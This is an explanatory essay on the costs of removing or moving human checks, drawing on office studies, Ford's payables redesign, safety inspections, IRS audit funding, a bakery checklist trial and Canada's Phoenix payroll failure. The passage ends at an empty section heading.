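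Redesigning a check is most promising when it is clear where reviewers fail. In 29 of the 43 unsuccessful cases in the programming study, participants never tested a specific requirement. This suggests telling reviewers what the automatic tests leave out and giving them time to try it. More screens and summaries may not help. Participants still accepted as many wrong answers as before when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed the requirements for them. A redesigned check therefore needs the same test as the old one, based on the errors it catches, because reviewers in that study became faster and more confident without catching a larger share of errors.

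## Office studies of cutting clerical staff

When a firm dismisses a clerk, it may no longer need the clerk's work, or it may end up paying someone more expensive to do it. From 1985, Peter Sassone, an economist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran twenty case studies of departments in five large American corporations and found highly paid staff doing a good deal of clerical work. Much of this work was support, such as preparing charts, rather than human checks. The studies are still relevant to checks because the firm itself bore the cost of moving the work and could have found that cost by keeping better records.

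### How firms justified office computers

Sassone's *Cost Benefit Analysis of Information Systems* (1988) reviews eight methods firms used to decide whether a computer system was worth buying. Perhaps the most common was to compare the system's cost with the costs it would remove, mainly clerks' wages. Managers usually had the data, and top executives found the result easy to follow. But the method assumes that the new system is at least as useful as the old arrangement, so it leaves out any errors the clerks used to catch.

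In one of Sassone's examples, a system costs $100,000 a year and replaces clerks who cost $20,000 each, so it breaks even if it replaces five. If each clerk also prevented $5,000 of errors a year that the system lets through, replacing one would save only $15,000, and the system would have to replace seven. A firm that counted only what the clerks cost and expected to replace six would buy the system and lose money.

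The accounts for office computers were also incomplete. Sassone writes that the computers' costs were "immediate, certain and tangible", while their benefits were often distant and uncertain. It was therefore hard to justify a system that helped engineers do better work, and much easier to justify one that removed clerical jobs. If firms followed these calculations, they would have favoured automation that cut staff, without necessarily automating more overall.

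### Professionals doing clerical work

Sassone recorded how staff used their time in what he called a work profile matrix. A firm could fill one in from surveys or time logs, though he warned that this can be slow and expensive. The figures below are his illustration of the method, not results from the case studies. Non-productive time includes travelling, waiting and searching for information.

| | Managerial work | Professional work | Clerical work | Non-productive time |
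|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Professionals | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Secretaries | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The computer scientist Cal Newport describes Sassone's 1992 findings in *On the Law of Diminishing Specialization*. In one marketing department, senior professionals spent more than a day a week preparing charts and graphs for presentations. Corporate bankers at a large commercial bank spent more than a quarter of their time on routine dealings with clients. Sassone estimated that a typical office could produce the same valuable output with more support staff and fewer managers and professionals, saving over 15% of its payroll, or about $7,400 per employee per year.

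Employing more people can lower costs. In a hypothetical example, a department has 36 professionals at $80,000 each and 4 secretaries at $40,000 each, who divide their time as in the table above. The professionals do 25.2 person-years of professional work a year (36 × 70%) and 7.2 of clerical work (36 × 20%). If secretaries took over the clerical work, each professional could spend 90% of the time on professional work, and 28 of them would be enough (28 × 90% = 25.2). The department would need nine more secretaries (9 × 80% = 7.2).

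| Staffing | Professionals | Secretaries | Total staff | Payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals do some clerical work | 36 | 4 | 40 | $3,040,000 |
| Secretaries do all of it | 28 | 13 | 41 | $2,760,000 |

The second arrangement costs $280,000 less, or 9%, for the same output. A manager with a limit of 40 staff could not adopt it.

Suppose the department starts with 28 professionals and 13 secretaries, buys everyone a computer, and dismisses nine of the secretaries. Payroll falls by $360,000 at once. The professionals take over the typing and filing at the same salaries, so their professional work drops from 25.2 person-years to 18, a fall of 29%. Restoring it would take eight more professionals, at $640,000. The payroll report doesn't show the lost work. If the department hires those eight people over the next few years, the extra spending may look like it comes from a growing workload.

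The dismissals would still be right if the computers sped up clerical work enough. In this example, the department would come out ahead if the computers cut the time clerical work takes by more than about 44%, before counting the cost of the computers.

None of this loss falls on customers or even on another department's budget, so a firm can't be accepting it because someone else bears it. The firm lacks a record of how people spend the hours it already pays for. The marketing professionals presumably knew they were making charts, but no ordinary account showed how many hours this took or how the total compared with the price of an assistant.

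### How far to trust the estimate

Sassone did not choose the twenty departments at random, so the 15% may not apply to other offices, even of the same period. Sassone also calculated the saving that restructuring would achieve, rather than measuring it in offices that had restructured. A real department might struggle to hand over its clerical tasks so neatly. A banker who answers a client's routine question may learn something that helps win the next loan, and explaining a chart to an assistant can take as long as drawing it.

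The method has a further difficulty. Many firms valued a computer system by multiplying the time it saved by the worker's salary. Sassone objected that this ignores what people do with the time, and he worked out the value of each kind of work from what firms pay for it. With the invented salaries above, a year of clerical work is worth v_c and a year of professional work v_p, where

0.8 · v_c = $40,000, so v_c = $50,000

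0.7 · v_p + 0.2 · v_c = $80,000, so v_p = $100,000

Under the salary method, a system that frees 10% of a professional's time saves $8,000. Under Sassone's method, it is worth $10,000 if the professional spends the freed time on more professional work, $5,000 if they spend it on clerical work, and nothing if they spend it chatting.

These values assume that firms already divide work sensibly among their staff, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that a typical office wasted 15% of its payroll. The staffing calculation doesn't need this assumption, because it only holds output constant and compares salaries. Electronic Data Systems, a computer-services company, partly funded Sassone's 1988 paper, which also concludes that the salary method tends to undervalue office systems.

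It is less clear that computers caused the problem than that the problem existed. Newport considers them a major cause because they let managers do tasks that had required support staff. A newspaper column quoted in Isegoria's *Administrative assistants did not do management, but managers did do administration* links the same "law of diminishing specialisation" to rank, with more senior people more likely to do a bit of everything. That pattern could have existed before computers. The bankers' routine client work, in particular, doesn't sound like something word processors created.

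The journalist Rowland Manthorpe argues in *The case of the disappearing secretary* that most secretarial work was spread across all staff rather than removed, so that office workers now type their own letters, book their own travel and file their own receipts. About 18% of American workers had clerical or secretarial jobs in 1984, and about 1.1% were secretaries or administrative assistants in 2023. Comparing these figures exaggerates the decline because the first covers far more occupations. Manthorpe also notes that much administration continues under names such as compliance and human resources.

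Some tasks disappeared because nobody on a manager's salary wanted to do them. Manthorpe cites a British report from 1996 that found that managers at some meetings jotted down a few bullet points where a secretary would once have taken full minutes. This saved money if nobody needed the minutes, but it removed a record that could have settled later disagreements.

### Ford's accounts payable department

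*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) argues that firms waste computers when they use them to speed up old procedures. Its best-known example is the department that paid Ford's suppliers, which employed more than 500 people in North America in the early 1980s. Managers expected new computers and tidier procedures to cut that number by about 20%. They then learned that Mazda did the same job with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford judged its department to be five times too large.

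Under the old procedure, the department received a copy of each purchase order, a record of the goods' arrival, and the supplier's invoice. A clerk had to match 14 items of data across the three documents before Ford could pay. When items didn't match, clerks held up the payment and investigated, which took most of the department's time.

Ford then asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. Its buyers entered each order in a shared database. When goods arrived, a clerk at the receiving dock looked for a matching order. If there was none, the goods went back. Otherwise the clerk accepted them, and the computer compared the part number, unit of measure and supplier code with the order and prepared the payment. Where Ford introduced this process, the number of staff fell by 75%.

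Part of the old check became unnecessary because suppliers no longer sent invoices to compare with orders. Dock clerks and buyers took over other parts. The clerks had to learn to use computers and decide whether to accept deliveries, and the buyers had to make sure each order specified where to send the payment. At least one supplier kept printing invoices for its own books, threw them away, and reconciled Ford's payments against these unsent invoices. Hammer's 75% doesn't include this extra work.

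The extra work would have had to be large to cancel the saving. Suppose Ford removed 375 of 500 jobs, and 1,000 dock clerks each spent half an hour of an eight-hour day on the new task. Their time would equal about 62 full-time jobs, a sixth of those removed.

The effect on errors is harder to judge because Hammer gives no error rates from before or after the change. He says that financial information became more accurate because the financial and physical records no longer disagreed. But two records can agree because both come from the same mistaken entry. An invoice independently recorded what the supplier thought it had sent and at what price. Without it, a buyer's mistake about the price could carry through to the payment, and suppliers have more reason to report underpayment than overpayment.

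Hammer also wrote as an advocate. He ran a consulting firm, and the management magazine strategy+business describes the Ford story as one of the foundations of a new kind of consulting practice that he and his colleagues built. The magazine says that Ford eliminated three quarters of the department, but omits Hammer's qualification that this happened where the new process was in place. A profile in the Los Angeles Times (1993) calls him "a bit of a showman" with a taste for hyperbole. Hammer describes the procedure in enough detail to show why Ford needed fewer clerks, but he chose a success to promote redesign, so the case can't show how often redesign succeeds.

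### Unnecessary checks and moved checks

In both the Ford case and the invented office, one department's wage bill falls immediately, so its accounts don't show whether a check has become unnecessary or other people now perform it. That depends on whether the error can still occur and, if so, who now looks for it. The examples below come from Hammer and Manthorpe.

| Work that clerks or specialists used to do | What became of it |
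|---|---|
| Comparing Ford's orders with invoices | Unnecessary, since there are no invoices |
| Comparing Ford's orders with deliveries | Moved to the receiving dock and a computer |
| Checking data that an insurer typed into as many as five systems | Unnecessary, since staff enter it once |
| Replacing outdated pages in every copy of a manual | Unnecessary if everyone opens the same online copy |
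| Typing managers' letters | Moved to the managers |
| Making simple repairs to customers' equipment | Moved to the customers, with advice by telephone |

Moving work to customers turns a cost the firm used to bear into an external cost. Customers may still prefer to do the work themselves, because they no longer have to wait for a technician who might arrive without the right part.

Removing a check can also be right when the error remains possible but costs too little to matter. Hammer describes a manufacturer whose purchasing department handled every order, including those for inexpensive items, which made up about 35% of the total. Processing such an order often cost more than the goods. The firm let its units buy directly from approved suppliers with a bank card and compared the bank's records with its own accounts at the end of each month.

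Mutual Benefit Life, an insurer, is a more doubtful case. An application there once went through as many as 30 steps and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company then gave each application to one case manager, who used an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules) and could consult an underwriter or doctor on hard cases. The average time fell to between two and five days, and the company cut 100 field office positions. Many of the old steps only passed papers along, but some of the 19 people may have caught one another's mistakes. Hammer reports the speed and volume of processing, but not whether the insurer accepted more bad risks.

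Separate budgets can also protect checks that nobody needs. Ford found that redesigning accounts payable alone was futile, because the solution required changes in purchasing and receiving. A manager judged only on the receiving dock's costs would have had good reason to refuse the extra work, however much it saved Ford elsewhere. The timing of cuts also matters. Ford reduced staff where the new process was running, whereas the Canadian government let pay advisors go before it had a working replacement. Ford's success with invoices is also weak evidence about other kinds of checks at the company, which brought back quality engineers in 2026.

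### Doctors' records and AI note-taking

Doctors now face a version of Sassone's problem. One commenter on Newport's essay wrote that electronic records had turned doctors into data-entry clerks, often working after hours, and that some paid a scribe out of their own pockets to write their notes. Another said that her husband, a doctor, had paid an assistant himself until his hospital saw the value and hired her. When he changed hospitals, he went back to entering his own data. These anecdotes can't show how common the problem is or how much time it takes, but they describe a burden that Sassone's office workers did not bear in the same way. When a doctor on a fixed salary spends an evening finishing notes at home, the hospital's accounts show no added expense.

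AI note-taking software, which listens to an appointment and drafts the note, could reverse the shift, but it would also give the doctor the new task of checking the draft. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends six minutes writing each note, or two hours in all. If checking a draft takes two minutes, the software saves 80 minutes a day. A doctor who signs the drafts without reading them saves the full two hours, but the notes go unchecked.

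A trial that measured only time would therefore score the careless doctor higher. A fair trial would also have to count the errors in signed notes, such as a wrong dose or a symptom the patient never mentioned, and compare them with the errors in notes that doctors write themselves. Doctors' own notes contain mistakes too, and a tired doctor writing at night may leave out more than the software does. If the signed drafts were as accurate as the doctors' own notes, the 80 minutes would be a real saving. A hospital could still misjudge the value of that time by multiplying the minutes by the doctor's salary, since the benefit depends on whether the time goes to patients, rest or more paperwork.

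## Statistical studies of inspection, staffing and error

Economists and accounting researchers have compared spending on supervision, inspection and staff with the injuries, lost sales or unpaid taxes that followed. They found that some human checks return more than they cost. Only a study of earnings targets helps explain why organisations cut such checks, because the others measure only what the checks achieve.

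### Injuries near an earnings target

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' profit per share, and a company's share price can drop if its profit falls short. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent. A manager who expects to miss by a cent or two therefore has a strong reason to make up the difference.

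In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether workers in such companies get hurt more often. They matched companies' accounts with the injury records that workplaces sent to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2002 to 2011. The sample had more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies and excluded financial and regulated firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel sorted the companies into those that missed the forecast badly, just missed it, met it or beat it by up to two cents, and beat it by more.

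The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees in the group that met or just beat the forecast, and 3.69 in the other groups. In a factory with 500 workers, that is about 21 injuries a year instead of 18. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5% to 15% higher when pressure to meet the forecast was greatest. They summarize the difference as roughly 12%.

Injuries peaked among companies that just beat the forecast, which suggests that some of them did so by doing something that also hurt workers. If financial trouble had caused the extra injuries, the peak should have been among companies that missed the forecast badly. If strong demand had caused them by keeping workers busy, it should have been among companies that beat the forecast comfortably.

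Safety spending is easy to cut because published accounts don't show it separately. Companies include it in selling, general and administrative expenses, so an investor who sees this total fall can't tell whether the company cut safety training or a sales conference. Caskey and Ozel couldn't see safety spending either, so they used unusual drops in discretionary spending per employee as a proxy. They found that larger drops were associated with more injuries among companies that just made the target.

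They also found signs of faster work. At these companies, a 10% increase in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries, compared with the other groups. A faster pace or longer hours can cause injuries even if a company keeps every supervisor and safety course, so it is unclear how many of the extra injuries came from missing checks.

Among the companies that just made the target, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Caskey and Ozel write on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that injuries are harder to overlook in these settings, whereas their usual costs are "opaque and indirect". But injuries are also more expensive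 in these settings, so a manager who understood the risk perfectly would respond in the same way. The results therefore fit the multitask model as well as they fit the idea that managers overlook safety.

Later studies of companies near the same target suggest that pressure to meet forecasts can lead to harm even when nobody misreads the accounts. UCLA Anderson Review describes one study in which companies that met or just beat forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to commit wage theft, such as denying overtime pay, and another in which they released 15% more toxins. Managers who withhold overtime pay presumably know what they are doing, and most of the harm from pollution is an external cost.

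The main threat to Caskey and Ozel's conclusion is that companies were not randomly assigned to the groups. Some companies may often narrowly meet forecasts because their managers are good at talking down analysts' expectations, and those managers may also push their factories hard all year. Employers also report their own injuries, so if companies under pressure hide some of them, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

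*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal governance is weak. Managers at widely followed companies are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts may therefore make most companies safer while their forecasts tempt the few that are about to miss them to compromise on safety.

### Safety inspections by lottery

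*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California regulators had chosen at random for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces. Random selection removes the doubt about whether companies that spend less on safety differ in other ways. The workplaces were single-site firms in high-injury industries. Each comparison firm came from the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart, had at least 10 employees, and had gone two years without an inspection.

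The study covered 1996 to 2006. The Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, reports that injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of workers' compensation claims fell by 26%. The average claim therefore cost about 18% less. If inspected firms had only discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries, the average remaining claim should have cost more. The lower average suggests that the inspections prevented real injuries, although a few severe cases can change the total substantially.

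The researchers found no effect on sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or survival. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, many firms had been doing less about safety than was in their own interest, as one would expect if their accounts hid the cost of injuries. But 818 firms are too few to rule out a small loss of business, and the study did not examine why the firms had left the hazards in place.

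The random selection was also weaker than the title implies. The researchers didn't know the full list from which the regulators drew, so they constructed their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The Department of Labor rates the causal evidence as moderate for these reasons, but notes that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

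OSHA's programme for the most hazardous workplaces outside construction chose many of its inspections at random. In a larger federal study, the same three researchers followed 13,251 workplaces that entered this lottery between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, being chosen reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over four years, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). There was again no significant effect on business.

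Each inspection that took place prevented about 0.8 injuries and cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury prevented. This estimate of the benefit is conservative, because 24% of the workplaces that OSHA didn't choose in a given year had an inspection within the next three. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, at about $1,400 per injury. They also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Neither cost per injury includes what employers spent to remove hazards.

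### Shop staff and stock

A retailer can cut its own staff, but not government inspectors, and it then loses the sales those staff would have produced. Ton (2008), in *The Effect of Labor on Profitability*, used data from a large retailer's stores over time and found that more labour went with higher profits. The benefit came through conformance quality, or how well staff carried out the store's procedures. More labour also went with better customer service, but service had no significant relationship with profit.

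CBS News' *Why You Shouldn't Lay Off Stock Clerks* reports that retailers often cut stock clerks first in a downturn because these workers have little contact with customers. But clerks keep products where shoppers expect to find them, and shoppers can't buy products that are still in the back room.

Ton argues that too much emphasis on payroll may lead managers to run stores with too few people. This fits the suspicion that accounting influences staffing cuts, but a link between staffing and profit can't show why managers chose their staffing levels. It may not show that adding staff raises profit either, since retailers assign more workers to stores where they expect to sell more.

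Fisher, Gallino and Netessine (2021), in *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, address this second problem by comparing each store's planned and actual staffing. The plan reflects expected sales, but a departure from it may be due to chance, such as a worker calling in sick. If sales drop when the store is unexpectedly short of staff, low demand is a less likely cause. The method can still mislead, because a snowstorm could keep both workers and customers at home, so it helps that the researchers also tried it in a field implementation.

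Some researchers argue that the effect of staffing on revenue varies by store, so staffing should vary too. A retailer that cuts every store's payroll by the same percentage may dismiss employees who bring in more than they cost at one store while keeping employees who don't at another.

### What a tax audit returns

Tax audits happen after someone files a return, later than most human checks, but their benefit is in dollars, so it is easier to compare with their cost. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) used internal accounting data and individual audit records from the US Internal Revenue Service. Across all audits of people filing for tax years 2010 to 2014, a dollar of audit spending initially raised $2.17, and for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of income it raised $3.20.

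To decide whether to cut its last few audits, the IRS needs to know the return on those audits, which can differ from the average. Boning and colleagues used the agency's 40% reduction in audits over those years to estimate the return on the audits it dropped. These audits had been better value than the average audit, because they brought in about as much revenue and economies of scale made them cheaper to add. An agency that multiplied the number of cancelled audits by the average cost of an audit would therefore overestimate the saving, as a department does when its estimate of savings includes rent that the firm will still have to pay.

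Audits also affect later tax returns. The researchers studied audits the IRS had assigned at random and found that an audit raised at least three times as much in future revenue as it did initially. An accounting system that credited auditors only with the tax they assessed would miss about three quarters of the revenue they bring in. With both effects counted, a dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth by income raises more than $12, and a dollar spent auditing people with below-median incomes raises $5.

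These estimates have two weak points. Most audits aren't random, and people the IRS selects because their tax returns look suspicious may change their behaviour more or less than others do. The 40% reduction wasn't random either, so other changes over the same years could have affected the returns. The $12 is also revenue, not a net gain to society, since taxpayers lose what the government collects and spend time on the audit. Boning and colleagues allow for this by comparing audits with other ways of raising money, and conclude that audits raise it with less harm to people's welfare.

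### How Congress scores audit spending

Before Congress votes on a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates its effect on the deficit, called the bill's score. In 2021, a House bill proposed an extra $80 billion for the IRS. The CBO unofficially projected that this would raise about $200 billion over a decade, for a net gain of $120 billion. But Accounting Today's *Biden agenda faces revenue doubt with IRS boost likely left out* quotes the CBO as saying that the extra revenue typically would not count in the bill's score. It would appear only in the CBO's general budget projections, after the bill became law.

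Under a rule called Guideline 14, scorekeepers must count the cost of extra administrative funding but ignore any revenue it brings in. The rule covers mandatory funding, meaning money provided outside the annual spending bills. It exists partly to stop Congress from using uncertain gains to offset definite spending. This is a reasonable worry, since almost any department could claim that its new staff would pay for themselves.

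However, scorekeepers do count the lost revenue when Congress cuts this kind of funding. Swagel (2023), in *Additional Information on the Estimate of Rescinding Funding for Tax Enforcement*, estimated that withdrawing $25 billion from tax enforcement would reduce revenue by $49 billion and increase deficits by $24 billion over ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Why are Changes to IRS Funding Always Scored as Increasing the Deficit?* (2023) notes that raising and lowering IRS funding are therefore both scored as increasing the deficit. For mandatory funding, the rule discourages Congress from adding new audits or cutting existing ones.

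The effect of a cut to IRS funding depends heavily on its size. The estimates below, from CBO's *How Changes in Funding for the IRS Affect Revenues*, cover 2024 to 2034. The last column shows the revenue lost per dollar of funding withdrawn.

| Funding withdrawn | Revenue lost | Added to deficits | Revenue lost per dollar withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.04 |
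| $20 billion | $44 billion | $24 billion | $2.20 |
| $35 billion | $89 billion | $54 billion | $2.54 |

The loss per dollar rises with the size of the cut because CBO expects the IRS to give up its least productive enforcement first. The smallest cut roughly breaks even, while the last $15 billion of the largest cut loses $3 for every dollar withdrawn. These returns are well below the $12 that Boning and colleagues found, but they cover a fixed period and start with the enforcement the IRS considers least worthwhile.

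Annual appropriations follow a similar rule, Guideline 3, but under it scorekeepers ignore revenue losses as well as gains. For example, a 2025 spending law withdrew $20.2 billion from IRS enforcement and compliance. According to PolicyRisk's *PAYGO Report*, the White House budget office expects the cut to reduce revenue, but scoring rules keep that loss off the scorecards that track whether new laws add to the deficit. CBO had estimated that a cut of about this size would reduce revenue by $44 billion.

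*IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that the IRS's supplemental enforcement funding has ended. Enforcement now depends mainly on annual appropriations, so the rule for scoring them matters more in 2026. Under that rule, a cut counts as a saving, and the lost revenue is not counted against it.

Unlike a firm with poor records, Congress has an estimate of the missing revenue and has chosen to leave it out of the score. Better measurement of what auditors bring in would not change the score unless Congress also changed the rule. The government that saves the salaries also loses the revenue, whereas cuts to telephone staff at HMRC, Britain's tax authority, mostly waste callers' time.

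### The IRS after the 2025 cuts

TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, reports that the agency's workforce fell by 25%. Audit revenue then dropped from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025, and the number of new audits of individuals fell by 30%. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* attributes the lost revenue largely to the staff reductions.

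Total enforcement revenue can understate the damage done by the cuts, because most of it comes from balances that taxpayers already owe. It fell by only 5%, from $98.7 billion to $93.8 billion, and stayed above its 2023 level. The Journal of Accountancy reports that collection revenue rose by 17% between 2023 and 2025, largely because the IRS resumed automated notices that it had paused intermittently during the pandemic. These notices can recover known debts without an auditor, but the IRS has to find undeclared income before it can collect tax on it.

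The 35% drop is not a good estimate of what the departed auditors were worth, because there is no comparison group and much of the loss may come later. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* notes that audits often take years to produce revenue. The IRS opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024. However, Treasury officials reported a 12% rise in enforcement revenue in the first five months of fiscal 2026.

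Officials also say that AI and other tools will help the IRS choose whom to audit and let it investigate with fewer staff, but The Accountant reports that they have not released comprehensive plans. If people continued to audit a random sample of returns, the results would show how much unpaid tax the software misses.

### Checklists that a bakery chain didn't need

Checks also have costs that accounts miss. A German bakery chain with 145 stores had its staff fill in 22 different checklists. For *Is This Really Kneaded?* (2024), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues interviewed 21 store managers and 18 workers and identified two checklists that took a lot of time and seemed to achieve little. On one, workers signed every day to confirm that they had done things such as make eye contact and smile. On the other, they noted the cash in the tills, sold-out products, computer problems and messages for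 the next shift. In April 2021, the chain dropped both lists in a randomly chosen half of its stores.

The researchers express the gain from removing a checklist as

gain = c + θ − m · p · k

where c is the cost of the time it takes, θ is the indirect cost of making staff feel distrusted, p is the chance of a problem, k is what a problem costs, and m is the chance that the checklist catches and solves it. The two lists together took the average worker about 70 minutes a week, or €14 at the typical wage of €12 an hour. Suppose that they caught half of all problems and each problem cost €100. They would then have to catch problems that arose about once every three or four weeks per worker just to cover the time, and more often if staff resented them.

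Over the ten-month trial, sales rose by 2.7% in the stores without the lists, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Food waste and theft did not measurably increase, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 3%. Undercover shoppers gave the stores similar scores. Monthly turnover fell by 35% among trained workers but rose by 20% among untrained workers, perhaps because the untrained workers had found the lists' structure useful.

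Before the trial, the chain's regional managers predicted which stores would benefit. Sales rose by 5.2% in the stores they picked and did not change in the others. The managers evidently knew something about the value of these checks that no account had recorded, which weakens the assumption that people can judge a check only by what the accounts show. Ordinary accounts omitted the time spent on the lists and the resentment they caused, so incomplete accounts can also lead a company to keep a bad check.

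The bakery trial removed checks but no staff, so it isn't direct evidence that a firm can safely dismiss reviewers. The MASAI breast-screening trial, which cut radiologists' workload, comes closer. A missed error is also less dangerous in a bakery than in a hospital. Friebel and colleagues searched one-star customer reviews for very bad experiences, such as food poisoning, and found no increase, but ten months in about 70 stores may not be enough to reveal a rare disaster.

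After the trial, the chain had all its stores stop using the list about smiling. It brought back the daily notes because some workers had found them useful.

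## Government audits and inquiries into automated services

Companies seldom publish what happened after they removed a human check, but governments sometimes have to, because auditors can demand documents and legislators can question officials in public. Canada's federal payroll is a well-documented case. In 2016 the government replaced a 40-year-old pay system with new software called Phoenix, after cutting the jobs of many of the specialists who corrected pay errors. Several audits, a consultants' study and testimony to Parliament record how much the government expected to save, when it cut the staff and what the errors cost. Amounts below are in Canadian dollars.

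### The planned saving

*Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study by Goss Gilroy, a consulting firm that the government hired, describes a failing computer system and high turnover among pay advisors under the old arrangement. In 2007, public servants sent ministers many complaints about late pay. In 2009, the government decided to buy new software and move the pay advisors of 46 departments and agencies to a single pay centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

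Canadian government pay advisors processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors, so they both produced the work and checked it. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government eliminated about 1,200 advisor posts in 46 departments and replaced them with 460 advisors and 90 support staff in Miramichi. Another 55 departments kept their roughly 800 advisors. The whole programme cost $310 million, and the government expected it to save about $70 million a year from the 2016–17 fiscal year.

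Most of that saving came from an assumption about workload, described in the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Each advisor had been handling the pay files of 184 employees on average. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, expected this to rise to 200 once the advisors worked in one place, and to 400 once they had Phoenix. At 400 files each, 460 advisors could serve all 184,000 employees of the 46 departments.

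Goss Gilroy puts the planned saving slightly higher, at $78.1 million a year, and divides it by source. Bringing the advisors together accounted for only $10.8 million. Linking the software to personnel records was supposed to save $35.3 million, letting employees and managers enter their own information $17.6 million, and automatic calculation and other efficiencies $14.4 million. Most of the planned saving therefore depended on the software working and people knowing how to use it.

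### How the saving set the launch date

The government planned to collect the full saving in the first year, so it started cutting staff well before the software was ready.

| Date | Savings and staff | Software and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Government approves the programme | Software budget set at $155 million |
| 2012 | Expected saving barely changes | IBM, the contractor, puts the cost at $274 million; executives cut functions to fit the budget |
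| October 2014 | Over 700 advisors receive notice, effective April 2016 | |
| June 2015 | | Executives cancel the pilot |
| July 2015 | | Department knows that Miramichi advisors manage 150 files each |
| February and April 2016 | First year of savings begins in April | Phoenix goes live in two waves |

Many advisors who received notice found other jobs early, and many others did not want to move to Miramichi. The offices ran short of staff before the launch, and unprocessed requests piled up. Goss Gilroy writes that a newcomer can take several years to learn federal pay, which follows more than 80,000 rules.

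The project's executives dealt with the $119 million gap between IBM's price and their budget by removing or postponing more than 100 functions. One of these functions processed retroactive pay, such as extra pay for an employee who has been standing in for a manager. The Auditor General of Canada found that the executives neither asked for more money nor re-examined the expected savings after these cuts.

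The pilot would have tested Phoenix in one department while the old system was still paying people. Executives cancelled it because the software had major defects and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. The defects were a good reason to postpone the pilot, but they also made it more necessary.

Marie Lemay, who became the department's most senior official after the launch, told the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2018) that the departure of the advisors largely determined the timetable. The government had already moved the launch from autumn 2015 to early 2016. Another delay would have pushed it past the end of the fiscal year, and departments would have had to ask for money to rehire people.

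The budget made a delay look more expensive than it was. Keeping the advisors would only have continued an existing expense, but departments' future budgets already assumed they were gone, so their salaries would have appeared as a new request. Because the government had counted the saving before it existed, it had a reason to discount evidence that the saving was not coming. This problem is different from failing to record errors.

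Keeping the advisors for another year would have cost about $70 million in lost savings, plus the cost of the project team. By the end of March 2017, the government had spent at least $145 million on fixing pay problems. By a rough calculation, a delay would have covered the advisors' salaries if it had avoided about half of that first-year spending.

### Checks that stayed on paper

Phoenix also weakened a check that the government meant to keep. Departments had to review and authorise their employees' pay before it went out. After the launch, the procurement department found that entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it restricted access. Pay advisors could not use parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. The Auditor General of Canada found that departments often learned at the last minute when they could log in, had to review pay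 in the evenings or at weekends, and could not always do the review.

Nobody measured how many errors this review caught before or after the change, so it is impossible to say how much damage the restriction did. Each uncaught error, however, became a new request for the advisors in Miramichi.

The checks on the project failed in a similar way. The department hired S.i. Systems to judge whether Phoenix was ready. The project's executives had authority over the reviewers and approved their questions and the list of people to interview. The reviewers spoke only to project staff. They concluded that Phoenix was ready, although they had found untested contingency plans and unresolved security risks.

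The Treasury Board Secretariat, which advises ministers on spending and on the government's role as an employer, commissioned a separate review from the consulting firm Gartner. Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old and new systems side by side. The report arrived on 11 February 2016, 13 days before the launch, and the executives did not consider its findings before going ahead.

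Both firms examined the same software in the same winter, so the contrast between them is informative. Reviewers who hear only from a system's builders are likely to share the builders' mistakes. An organisation that counted reviews without asking who controlled them would have recorded two checks on Phoenix.

Testing was incomplete as well. The department had listed 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. Auditors examined 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

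### Who bore the errors

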